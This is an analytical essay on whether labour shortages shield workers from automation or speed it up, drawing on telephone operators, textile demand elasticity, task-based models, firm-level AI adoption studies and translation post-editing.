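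Recruitment trouble was therefore a recorded motive, but it does little to explain which cities switched first. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates when cities switched to dialling and compared them with census data. Large cities switched earlier, but cities where more young women already had jobs, a sign of a tight labour market, did not. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least begun to switch, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest.

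As a telephone network grew, the cost of manual service rose faster than the number of customers. A system with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the possible connections, and a system with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. In a large city, a call might pass through several operators, each of whom had to know more exchanges and reach more positions on the board.

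*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), a companion study, concludes that the company automated because of this complexity "rather than labor market conditions". That may separate the two too sharply. The employment rate of all young women is a crude measure of how hard it was to find operators, and the share of young women's jobs that were at the switchboard was growing quickly before a city automated. The company was probably running short of recruits in those cities, but the cause was that each new subscriber created more work than the last, and a larger supply of recruits would not have changed that. The case is better evidence that shortages and automation can have a common cause than that one causes the other.

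The history of the telephone exchange also shows how slowly employers can automate even when they want to. Early equipment was no better or cheaper than a good operator. Dialling then required new telephone sets and directories, a new way of billing, and a public willing to dial its own calls. Callers had identified a line by its exchange name and a number, which they could not dial until engineers put letters beside the digits. Employers can therefore be short of staff for decades with a machine already on the market, and workers who take their continued employment as proof that their jobs are safe may only be seeing a delay.

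The shortage did not protect the women already working at the switchboards. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell 50% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next and compared operators in cities that switched with similar women elsewhere. Ten years later, the operators whose exchanges had switched were less likely to be in the same job and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

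Young women who entered the labour market later fared better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. In cities that depended on manufacturing, or where the Depression had left demand weak, other employers replaced fewer of the lost jobs. A general labour shortage does not necessarily save an occupation, but it can help people who lose their jobs in it, or would have entered it, find other work.

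Farm machines mostly did the work of people who had already left, and the American workers who remained neither gained nor lost much. AT&T's machines, however, did the work of people who were still employed there. The operators who kept their jobs were older on average and probably handled the harder calls. The company hired more clerks and mechanics, but its total employment in a city still fell by about 30%.

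### From pickers and operators to professions

Tomato pickers and telephone operators had not spent years qualifying, but skill alone does not exempt a profession from the same pattern. Acemoglu notes that early industrial machines replaced skilled artisans, while more recent technology has tended to complement college graduates. Whether a shortage of skilled people encourages a technology depends on whether that technology does their work or makes them more productive at it.

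Professional work does differ from picking tomatoes and connecting calls, which were narrow tasks with results that anyone could check. A professional's day combines many tasks, some of which depend on each other, and the law may require a qualified person for some of them. Even connecting calls was tied to billing, directories and customers' habits, and those links slowed AT&T's automation for decades. Such links are more common in a hospital or an engineering office than in a tomato field. In the published version of the operator study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) add that local operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk are likely to. Professionals may have longer to adjust than the operators did.

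In the example, scarcity mattered because the machine cost slightly more than the person. But a professional may cost $100 an hour, while software that drafts a document may cost a few dollars. Software that could do the whole job equally well at that price would be worth buying even without a shortage. Where the cost difference is that large, employers keep people because the software makes mistakes, cannot do the rest of the job or is not legally allowed to do it, so a shortage that raises pay by another 10% changes little.

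A shortage still matters because without the software some tasks would not get done. The task in the earlier example costs $20 by hand and $9 by machine. If each mistake costs $200 and a person makes one in every 50 tasks, mistakes add $4 and bring the cost by hand to $24. The machine makes one in every ten, which adds $20 and brings its cost to $29. An employer with enough staff will not use the machine, but one with empty posts will use it for the tasks that nobody is available to do, because a task worth $60 still leaves $31 towards the cost of owning the machine. At this stage the first view is right, and existing staff keep their work.

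The outcome changes if the machine's error rate falls below 7.5%, because the machine then costs less than the person. At 5%, it costs $19. An employer that used the machine to fill gaps already owns it, has adapted its procedures and knows where the machine fails, so it can automate the rest of the work sooner than an employer that never had a shortage. If inventors concentrate on the work that is hardest to staff, as San's patent data suggest they did on farms, the error rate will also fall fastest there.

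Two things could weaken this effect. Firms often rent software by the month, so they lose less money if they go back to people when the shortage ends. They still cannot recover the effort of reorganising the work, and they may have stopped training the people they would need. San also points out that if machines do more of the work, more workers become available and their wages may fall, which reduces the reason to develop the next machine. On that reasoning, a shortage encourages automation most at the beginning, while posts are still empty, and less as machines fill them. By then, workers have lost the strong position that scarcity gave them.

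## The case that shortages matter less than demand and the tasks left to people

Tomato pickers, telephone operators and Japanese carers all did jobs that employers struggled to fill, yet machines affected those jobs quite differently. On the third view, this is unsurprising because a shortage is mostly a symptom of something else, which may be fast-growing sales, slow training or a pay scale that no employer can change. None of these determines how many people employers will want once a machine does part of the work. That depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and on which tasks still need a person.

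### How much more customers buy

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a tool raises output per worker by 50% and competition forces firms to pass all the savings on to customers. Each unit now takes two-thirds as much labour, so the price falls by a third. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 84% more, because the effect compounds with each 1% cut in price. Firms then need 1.84/1.5 times as many workers, or 22% more. If the elasticity is 0.5, customers buy only 22% more and firms need 18% fewer workers.

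Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, starts from a price equal to the wage divided by output per worker. A 1% rise in output per worker lowers the price by 1%, which raises sales by the elasticity, but it also cuts the labour in each unit by 1%. Employment therefore changes by the elasticity minus one. For a larger gain that multiplies output per worker by *A*, with elasticity *ε*:

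employment after / employment before = *A*^(*ε* − 1)

| Elasticity | Change in sales after a 50% gain | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −33% |
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | none |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |

An elasticity of 1 keeps employment steady only if wages are the whole cost. If wages make up half of the price, cutting labour costs per unit by a third lowers the price by only a sixth. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by 31% and employment falls by 12%. Keeping employment steady would require an elasticity of about 2.2.

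The same rule applies to the earlier example of a field that has 70 workers and needs 100. With fixed demand, output per worker could rise 43% before any workers became surplus. If prices fall in line with costs, it could rise 104% when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1.5, no gain makes workers surplus, and a 50% gain worsens the shortage by raising the number employers want to 122. So when demand is inelastic, a shortage only delays the point at which workers become surplus.

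In occupations with chronic shortages, however, a seller with a waiting list has little reason to cut prices, and a public hospital may charge patients nothing. Until prices fall, the price elasticity of demand has no effect, and the number of jobs depends on the backlog and on whoever sets the budget.

### Why cloth stopped creating jobs

The elasticity of demand also changes over time. American mills began adopting the power loom in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. The industry weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but 16,000 by 2011.

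Bessen's explanation is that customers have many possible uses for cloth and value them differently. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Suppose these uses add up to 10 million yards, with values spread evenly from zero to $10 a yard, and customers buy cloth for every use they value above the price. Suppose also that workers earn $1,000 a year and wages are the only cost.

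| Price per yard | Yards sold | Spending | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 2 million | $16 million | 16,000 |
| $6 | 4 million | $24 million | 24,000 |
| $5 | 5 million | $25 million | 25,000 |
| $2 | 8 million | $16 million | 16,000 |
| $1 | 9 million | $9 million | 9,000 |

Employment grows as the price falls from $8 to $5, because each cut opens up many new uses. When the price halves from $2 to $1, few new uses remain, and 44% of the jobs disappear.

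Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen calls these estimates very rough. They come from fitting one curve to each industry's whole history, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of that curve. Imports also caused some of the later job losses. The rise and fall of employment is much better established than the exact elasticities.

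The growth phase in textiles lasted for over a century, long enough for generations of weavers to conclude that machines created jobs. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, says software is in a similar growth phase today but accepts that demand for it could also become saturated. An industry can have vacancies it cannot fill both before and after demand is saturated, so vacancies are a poor guide to which phase it is in.

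### When a machine can fill the whole post

Bessen's rule assumes that extra output still requires people. If a machine replaces them completely, selling more creates no jobs. Complete replacement has been rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared through automation by 2010. Bessen expected automation to remain partial for another ten or twenty years, partly because the AI of the time failed badly at many things people do. AI has since become far more capable, so that forecast is weaker evidence than the census record.

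*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for whole jobs alongside 300 people. Bessen's rule implies job growth at a demand elasticity of 1.5, but in the simulation about 22 fewer people had work. Firms expanded from 245 posts to 291, but AI filled about 36% of the jobs. The loss shrank to 12 jobs at an elasticity of 2, two at 4, and almost none at 8.

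At an elasticity of 2, cheaper AI reduced job losses because it led firms to expand. The loss was 12 jobs when AI cost 30% less than a person and 28 when it cost the same. The parameters are invented and wages are fixed, so the numbers do not describe any real market. The simulation also starts with more people than posts, the reverse of a shortage. The result that carries over is that the break-even elasticity is well above 1 when AI can take the new posts as well as the old ones.

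### The task that holds up the rest

When machines do only part of a job, the value of the tasks left to people matters. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) analyse jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In a simplified example, a worker has eight hours for a job with four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. The value of the finished work is the four qualities multiplied together, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine then does one task at a quality of 1, half as well as the person did, the worker can spend 2⅔ hours on each of the other three, and the value rises to about 19.

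Ignoring its cost, the machine is worth using for the first task once its quality exceeds 0.84. Each time it takes over a task, the person does the remaining ones better, so the machine's quality must reach 1.2 to justify a second task, 2 for a third, and 8 for the last. A machine of quality 4, twice as good as the original worker at everything, would do three tasks and leave the fourth to the person. Using the machine for that task too would halve the value of the work.

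Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that indices that add up a job's exposed tasks one by one overstate how many people AI will displace. They expect firms to adopt tools in bundles, because automating one task changes the gain from automating another. In the example, however, the person is most valuable just before the machine reaches 8, and a little more progress automates their last task.

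Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that between 2010 and 2023 American employers' demand for labour fell in tasks more exposed to AI. In their model, workers can offset some of this by shifting effort to less exposed tasks. An occupation with a few heavily exposed tasks should therefore do better than one with the same average exposure spread evenly across its tasks.

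None of this determines the number of jobs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, answers that lawyers in that position might have less work to do. If the price of legal work fell to a tenth and the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, firms would need about a third of their lawyers. With an elasticity of 1.5, they would need about three times as many. Firms might also keep more lawyers if clients paid for the extra care that each case could now receive, as in the four-task example.

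### Whether the simple or the expert tasks go

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) look at how much training the tasks left after automation require. They assume that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job. If automation removes the simple tasks, the job becomes more demanding, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

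Their main example is two American clerical occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks no longer computed prices or checked stock against specifications, but they still counted, stocked and weighed goods.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
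| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018, rating a task as more expert when its description used rarer and more specialised words. Losing simple tasks was associated with higher real pay and fewer jobs, while losing expert tasks was associated with lower real pay and more jobs. Separately, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink.

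Autor and Thompson concede that the number of accounting clerks may instead have declined because customers did not want much more bookkeeping as it got cheaper. They exclude this possibility from their model by assuming an elasticity above one. However, falling demand alone would normally lower pay, and pay rose by 39%. Some of that rise may have come from less expert clerks leaving, which raises average pay even if no one gets a raise.

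In this theory, automation comes first and can cause the shortage. When automation makes a job harder, fewer people qualify for it, just as if labour supply had fallen. Where pay adjusts slowly, the likely result is a shortage of people for the remaining work, even in an occupation that is shrinking. Employers who complain that they cannot find experts may have caused the problem through their own earlier automation.

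German evidence gives the theory modest support. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, linked job advertisements to administrative pay records for 2017–2023. They found no clear effect on the average worker when local employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills. Among experts, who hold the most complex jobs and make up 16% of full-time workers, a doubling of the share of such advertisements raised earnings by 0.65%, or about €403 a year. Other workers' earnings fell by up to 0.3%. These effects are small, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. The study measures demand for AI skills, not which tasks employers automated, so it cannot separate the two cases that Autor and Thompson describe.

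Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that a single technology can raise the barrier to one occupation while opening another to more people. A shortage in an occupation does not show which effect the technology will have there.

### Tasks that only a person may do

Some tasks stay with people because of laws, payment rules or liability, such as a radiologist signing a report. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that adds the risks of legal breach and lost reputation to the cost of mistakes. By that accounting, a machine that costs $5 per document but carries a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty has an expected cost of $105 per document, so the firm uses a person at $60, or even at $72 in a shortage.

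In their model, a rule that people must do a minimum share of the work keeps people in that work even where AI is cheaper. Such a rule may still protect few jobs. If a document takes an hour, including 12 minutes for a check that only people may do, one person can handle five times as many documents when a machine does the rest. Unless the volume of work grows, the rule protects one job in five.

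Banerjee and colleagues take the rules as given, but governments change rules, and shortages are one reason they do. The nurse practitioners described earlier gained the right to diagnose and prescribe after physicians became scarce. This is a weak point in the third view, because a shortage may have little effect while a task is reserved but considerable influence on how long it stays reserved.

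### Augmentation without enough customers

If demand decides the outcome, augmentation should reduce employment wherever customers do not want much more of the product. This fits the Loaiza and Rigobon study described at the start, which linked augmentation to job losses. The link was stronger for automation, according to *How humans and AI can complement each other in the workplace* (2025). MIT Sloan reports that jobs grew in occupations that rely on abilities such as empathy, judgement and creativity. MIT Sloan (2025) had announced the research with a more reassuring headline, that AI is "more likely to complement, not replace, human workers".

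Other research points the opposite way on augmentation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work in which demand for labour fell in occupations prone to automation and rose in those prone to augmentation. Differences in period and method may explain the conflict. Differences in how strongly customers respond to price could also explain it, because the same gain in output per worker can add jobs in one market and remove them in another. Augmentation scores do not measure that response.

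### Whether a shortage is itself a sign of demand

Those who think shortages protect workers can object that a shortage is itself evidence about demand and the tasks left to people. Employers lack staff because customers want more than they can get, or because the skill is hard to acquire. Bessen's own account supports this objection, since he expects demand to be elastic where technology meets large unmet needs.

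On this view, a shortage shows how much work buyers want at today's price, while elasticity measures how much more they would want at a lower one. A town can be short of emergency electricians, but its residents would not have more emergencies if electricians charged less. Even large unmet needs can eventually be met, as happened with cloth. Skills that take people years to learn are also not necessarily hard for machines. For example, computers took over the expert part of the inventory clerk's job.

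The reply shows that a shortage alone doesn't prove workers are safe from automation, but shortages are still informative. One that persists while pay and sales both rise is better evidence of strong demand than one caused by a frozen pay scale. The third view is also hard to test. Few people know how elastic demand for an occupation's work is before prices fall, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards by saying that demand was or was not elastic enough. Testing the view requires estimating, before the machines arrive, both demand and the tasks that will be left to people.

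### Where the three positions disagree

Similar occupations with and without a shortage are hard to find, but the positions also differ on several things that are easier to observe.

| Point in dispute | If shortages protect workers | If shortages invite automation | If demand and remaining tasks decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which employers adopt AI first | Short-staffed ones may, to get waiting work done | Short-staffed ones do, starting with the posts they cannot fill | Those with the most to gain in cost or quality, with or without vacancies |
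| Existing staff after adoption | They keep their jobs until the backlog is gone | They keep them at first, then lose them as the machine improves | They keep them if sales grow faster than output per worker |
| Two occupations with the same technology, one short of staff | The short-staffed one loses fewer jobs | The short-staffed one loses jobs sooner | Both lose or gain alike if customers respond alike and the same tasks remain |
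| Pay | Stays high while posts are empty | Rises less than the shortage alone would suggest, because machines limit it | Rises if simple tasks go, falls if expert tasks go |
| Newcomers | Employers keep hiring and training them | Employers automate junior posts that they struggle to fill | Hiring falls if simple tasks go, even while experts do well |
| End of the shortage | Protection ends | Machines stay, and employers do not return to people | Little changes unless customers or rules change |
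| Removal of a rule that reserves a task | The shortage still protects staff | Employers that already use machines to fill gaps automate the task quickly | Jobs fall unless customers buy much more |

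## Whether employers who cannot fill posts adopt AI sooner

If a shortage of workers makes automation profitable, employers with unfilled posts should be among the first to adopt AI. A study of German firms and another of American companies both find that they are. This finding fits two of the three views, however, because employers would adopt AI whether they wanted to clear a backlog or replace staff. It is much harder to tell from existing data what happens to the staff afterwards.

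### Unfilled posts in German firms

Carioli and colleagues used an annual German innovation survey of firms. The broad count of hard-to-fill posts described earlier comes from the 2018 survey and covers 2017. The 2019 survey asked whether each firm used AI, such as image recognition or machine learning. The researchers excluded firms that had adopted AI before 2017, so that the shortage would come before the technology. Of the 1,095 firms with hard-to-fill posts, 4.2% used AI, compared with 2.1% of the other 1,878.

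Only 86 firms in the sample used AI, so those percentages represent about 46 and 40 firms. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. Chance alone probably does not explain the gap, but its size is uncertain. Part of the gap also reflects other differences between the two groups. A typical short-staffed firm had about 39 employees, compared with 19 for a typical firm without a shortage, and larger firms adopt AI more often. The gap shrank to 1.2 points once the researchers held size, research spending, industry and several other features constant.

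The number of hard-to-fill posts predicted AI use better than whether a firm had any. A firm of average size with none had an estimated 2.4% chance of using AI. Five such posts added 2.2 percentage points, while hiring five more employees added only 0.2.

These figures could also arise if plans to use AI cause shortages. A manufacturer that plans to use AI to spot defects in photographs may advertise for computer scientists, fail to find them and report a shortage before it reports using AI. Carioli and colleagues tried to rule this out with two instruments, which are outside conditions that make hiring easier or harder but should not otherwise influence whether a firm uses AI. One is the number of people in the firm's district who worked for companies that went bankrupt in 2017, since many of them would be looking for jobs. The other is the average number of vacancies among firms in the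 same district and narrow industry, which compete for the same recruits. The researchers used these conditions to predict each firm's hard-to-fill posts and found that firms with higher predictions used AI more. The estimated effect was about twice as large as in the plain comparison.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the vacancy instrument, because bankruptcies predict hiring trouble only weakly. The vacancy instrument is also the more doubtful of the two. A district where software firms have many vacancies may also have universities and AI suppliers that make adoption easier whether or not a firm is short of staff. The instrument is also an average over the survey's own respondents, and few of them can share both a district and so narrow an industry, so it may partly count the firm's own vacancies. The estimated effect for firms with any hard-to-fill post is 6.2 percentage points,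 but only 4.2% of those firms used AI at all, so the estimate is too high to take literally as an average for short-staffed firms. The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

The link between shortages and AI came almost entirely from firms seeking graduates or people with skills in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Among firms that needed neither, having more hard-to-fill posts was not associated with more AI use. Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms use AI to make up for scarce experts, much as Autor hopes. But firms already planning to use AI would also have been looking for graduates in computer science and statistics. The survey did not cover whether AI did the work of the unfilled posts. More than half of the 86 firms used AI in the products or services they sell, which may have had little to do with their vacancies.

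The researchers also checked 2,183 of the firms in the surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025. Firms that had any hard-to-fill post in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report using AI in at least one of those years. The gap was 4.3 points among firms that had not adopted AI by 2019, so the finding is unlikely to be a chance result from the 86 early adopters. But these later estimates do not use the instruments, and firms that wanted computer scientists in 2017 may simply have been quicker to adopt any digital technology since.

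### What American managers told investors

Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, trained a language model to find sentences about labour shortages in transcripts of the quarterly conference calls where managers of listed companies discuss results with analysts. The 119,004 transcripts came from 4,261 American companies between 2005 and 2021. A company's exposure in a given year is the share of its sentences that concern shortages. This measure rose after the United States tightened immigration policy in 2017 and after it raised unemployment benefits in 2020, and it predicted faster growth in staff costs per employee. This suggests that managers were not merely blaming shortages for poor results.

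More exposed companies spent more on equipment and research in the following year. Over the next three years they produced more patents for production processes, but other patents showed no clear increase. They also invested more in AI staff and produced more AI patents. San found a similar pattern after the bracero programme ended, when patents rose most for the harvesting work that farms could no longer staff.

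Companies with repeated exposure increased their research and process patents more strongly. This matters for chronic shortages because a machine that takes five years to pay for itself is a poor investment if the vacancy will last only one. Companies that had difficulty raising money increased wages more and invested less in labour-saving technology. Scarce workers thus seem to have gained most where their employers could not afford that technology, which supports the second view's claim that machines limit how far a shortage raises pay.

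Harford and colleagues also found that exposed companies later had fewer employees per million dollars of assets. This ratio can fall without job losses. A company with 1,000 employees and $200 million of assets has five employees per million. The ratio falls to four if the company buys $50 million of equipment and keeps everybody, or if it buys nothing and dismisses 200 people.

The measure also combines all of a company's occupations. A haulage firm that is short of drivers but buys software to plan routes with fewer office staff would count as having responded to the shortage with technology. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, when companies mostly had to employ specialists to use AI. Firms can now buy AI by subscription, so access to finance probably matters less.

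### Shortages that slow adoption

Acemoglu's theorem implies that a shortage of workers discourages technology that would make those workers more productive. Lipowski found evidence of this in *No Teens, No Tech*, a study of German firms that train young people, where shortages of young workers held back investment in technology. New equipment often comes with new ways of working, and a firm without trainees has fewer people to learn them.

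Employers need skilled people to adopt AI, so skill shortages can also delay it. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports on a European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in the euro area. Around 70% used AI in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant. Employers in the OECD's surveys also named a lack of skills as a major barrier to adopting AI. A hospital that cannot find radiologists has a reason to buy software that reads scans, but it may have to wait if it cannot find technicians to install and check the software. Studies that count all vacancies together combine these two effects, so they may understate how strongly a shortage of workers encourages employers to adopt AI that can do those workers' jobs.

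### From adopting AI to employing fewer people

Most employers that use AI report that it has not changed the size of their workforce. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises a US Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 95.7% reported no effect on total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect over the previous three years, but the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

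On 1 December 2026 the OECD published early results from surveys of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* finds no widespread displacement so far, but a greater risk for low-skilled workers and people early in their careers. Коммерсантъ's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the results, adds that 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the past year and 11% had reduced it, while 12% of employers not using AI had reduced theirs. Of the employers that cut staff because of AI, 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both.

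Growing firms may be quicker to buy AI, so the similar rates of staff cuts do not show that AI had no effect. Such surveys also miss people a firm would have hired without AI. Suppose a firm with 50 employees would have grown to 54 in two years, but it adopts AI and grows only to 51. Its manager can correctly report that staff numbers rose, although the firm employs 6% fewer people than it would have without AI.

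*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records of every wage payment to compare firms that first used AI in 2023 with non-adopters, measuring each firm's employment against its prior trend. After two years, adopters were 6% further below trend than non-adopters, and by late 2025 they were 11% further below. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The gap was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others. Adopters hired less but did not dismiss more people, and wages did not change.

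This is the best evidence here that adopting AI can lead firms to employ fewer people, but it does not show what happens in a shortage. A short-staffed firm may hire fewer people because it has stopped advertising posts it could never fill. In that case AI is doing work that the firm could not find people to do, as the first view predicts, and nobody loses a job. The firm may also no longer want the applicants it does get. Bonin and colleagues observed the people firms employed, not their unfilled posts, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

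Firms also replace labour where there is no sign of a shortage. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Ryan Stevens (2026) of the payments company Ramp studied how much its customers spent on websites for hiring freelancers. Over half of the businesses using these sites in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The heaviest users moved most towards AI, spending about three cents more on it for every dollar they cut from freelancers. These businesses' spending on freelancers had been unusually high in late 2021, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The three cents also exclude the cost of engineers and of AI from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, a saving anywhere near that size gives firms a reason to switch even when freelancers are easy to find. Studies of employees do not count freelancers' losses, because freelancers are not on the payroll.

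Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found no fall in job advertisements at American firms or industries that use more AI. But they point out that these totals could hide a large fall in some occupations if firms advertised other jobs instead.

### Following the workers in the scarce occupation

The studies by Carioli and colleagues and by Harford and colleagues make it likely that a shortage brings AI into a firm somewhat sooner. Neither study followed the radiographers or programmers already employed there, so the results do not show whether those workers kept their jobs, earned more or less, or ended up doing different work.

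Studies of Japanese nursing homes offer the closest evidence, because they measure staffing in the scarce occupation itself. Stanford's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes the result as higher employment "without displacing workers". A 2021 version of the same research by Eggleston and colleagues also found that regular nurses' monthly wages fell in homes that adopted robots, which the researchers thought consistent with a lighter burden of care. The shortage therefore did not protect these nurses' monthly pay, even though it preserved jobs. The data describe nursing homes, so they do not show what happened to carers who left.

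Some evidence suggests that AI can also end a shortage by reducing the number of people employers want. *How do structural trends affect labour shortages and mismatch?*, an OECD working paper covering 34 sectors in 26 countries, found that labour shortages shrank where AI that substitutes for workers became more common. This solves the employer's problem, but for workers it could mean either that AI did the work of the empty posts or that they lost their bargaining power.

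To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the same occupation across four groups of employers. The figures below are invented and show how the number of people employed in that occupation changes over three years.

| Before AI arrived | Adopted AI | Did not adopt AI | Effect of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer was short of staff | −2% | +3% | −5 points |
| Employer was fully staffed | −7% | +2% | −9 points |

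With these figures, the shortage would have protected workers, because adoption caused a drop four points smaller where staff were scarce. If the drop had been 12 points for short-staffed employers, the second view would be right. Roughly equal effects in both rows would support the third.

The comparison requires data on each occupation's vacancies before the employer adopted AI and on the tasks the AI then did. It also requires individual workers' pay records, to show whether those who left found similar jobs elsewhere. Such records would combine the effect of higher productivity across the whole firm, which can raise demand for all its workers, with the effect of changes in the tasks left to each kind of worker. The model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers a way to separate the two.

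The study would also need something other than the employer's own plans to determine who gets the technology and who is short of staff, as subsidies did for robots in Japan and the end of the bracero programme did for farm labour. It would need far more than 86 adopters, of whom only about 46 were short-staffed and probably few were short of the same occupation. It would also have to cover several years, since the gap in Denmark nearly doubled between the second year and late 2025. Most of what it needs already exists, but in separate sources. The German survey records vacancies and AI use, and the Danish records follow employment month by month.

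## Translation: whether cheaper output creates more work for people

Translators have had usable automation for longer than most professionals. Google Translate launched in 2006, became a phone app in 2010 and switched to a much better neural system in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Translation offers a long record of what happens when output gets cheaper. It is less useful for judging the effects of a shortage, because most written translation probably never had a shortage of translators.

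### Whether translators were ever scarce

European countries report each year which occupations have too few workers and which have too many. EURES, the European network of employment services, defines a surplus in its *Shortages and surpluses dashboard 2024* as more qualified people seeking work in an occupation and place than there are jobs. For 2025, only Bulgaria, Denmark and Italy reported a shortage of "translators, interpreters and other linguists", while fourteen countries, including Germany, France and Spain, reported a surplus (Fischer-Barnicol, Lechtenfeld and colleagues, 2026, *Transnational matching possibilities to alleviate labour market imbalances*). For nurses, 20 countries reported a shortage and one a surplus.

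British evidence is harder to interpret. The UK's interim shortage list includes "authors, writers and translators", and Chambers' *Which UK work visas are hit by the MAC's Temporary Shortage List* reports that the Migration Advisory Committee would drop them from the list. But the committee turned down 54 of the 82 occupations it reviewed, and only seven of those failed its shortage test, so it may have turned down translators for a reason other than the shortage test.

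We would expect a surplus of workers in written translation, because anyone who knows two languages and has an internet connection can offer it from anywhere. Online marketplaces also brought many freelancers from poorer countries into the trade during the 2010s.

Interpreters, who translate speech, are a different case because a court or hospital needs one at a particular hour, often in the room and sometimes with a local qualification. Complaints of shortage date back to at least 2009, when The Translation People's *EU concerned about shortage of linguists* reported that the European Commission expected a serious lack of native English-speaking interpreters. But official lists do not count interpreters separately, and pay may explain some of the complaints. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026), by a doctoral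 researcher, describes low pay, insecurity and weakening bargaining power among interpreters whom British public services hire through contractors. A hospital that cannot find interpreters on those terms has a shortage in the sense used here, but better terms might end it.

Translators of rare languages may be scarce, and machines translate those languages badly. Both can have the same cause, since a language with few writers and translators also has little text for training a machine. If these translators keep their work, the shortage may not be the reason.

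Written translation therefore cannot show whether a shortage protects workers, but it can show whether cheaper output creates enough new work to keep people employed, which is the third view's central claim. Comparing translators with interpreters would not isolate the effect of a shortage either, because the two groups also face different technology and rules.

### From translating to correcting

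Post-editing means correcting a machine's draft instead of translating the original from scratch. Large agencies began switching to it before generative AI. In 2017 RWS, one of the largest, announced that it was replacing more than 100 in-house translators with post-editors, according to *Are Translators Necessary*, a critical essay published by APsA, an association of American psychoanalysts. By 2024 post-editing was the industry's main way of working, according to a market report cited in Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators*.

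If a machine's draft doubles a translator's speed and the agency halves the rate per word, hourly pay stays the same, but the translator needs twice as much text to fill the week. For example, a translator earns $80 an hour by producing 400 words an hour at 20 cents a word, or 800 words an hour at 10 cents. The table shows the effect on a translator whose clients supply 16,000 words a week.

| | Words per hour | Rate per word | Pay per hour | Hours per week | Pay per week |
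|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 400 | 20 cents | $80 | 40 | $3,200 |
| Post-editing, twice as fast | 800 | 10 cents | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Post-editing, half as fast again | 600 | 10 cents | $60 | 27 | $1,600 |
| Post-editing, no faster | 400 | 10 cents | $40 | 40 | $1,600 |

Weekly pay halves in every case unless the translator gets more text to work on. Working speed only determines how many hours the translator has left to look for it.

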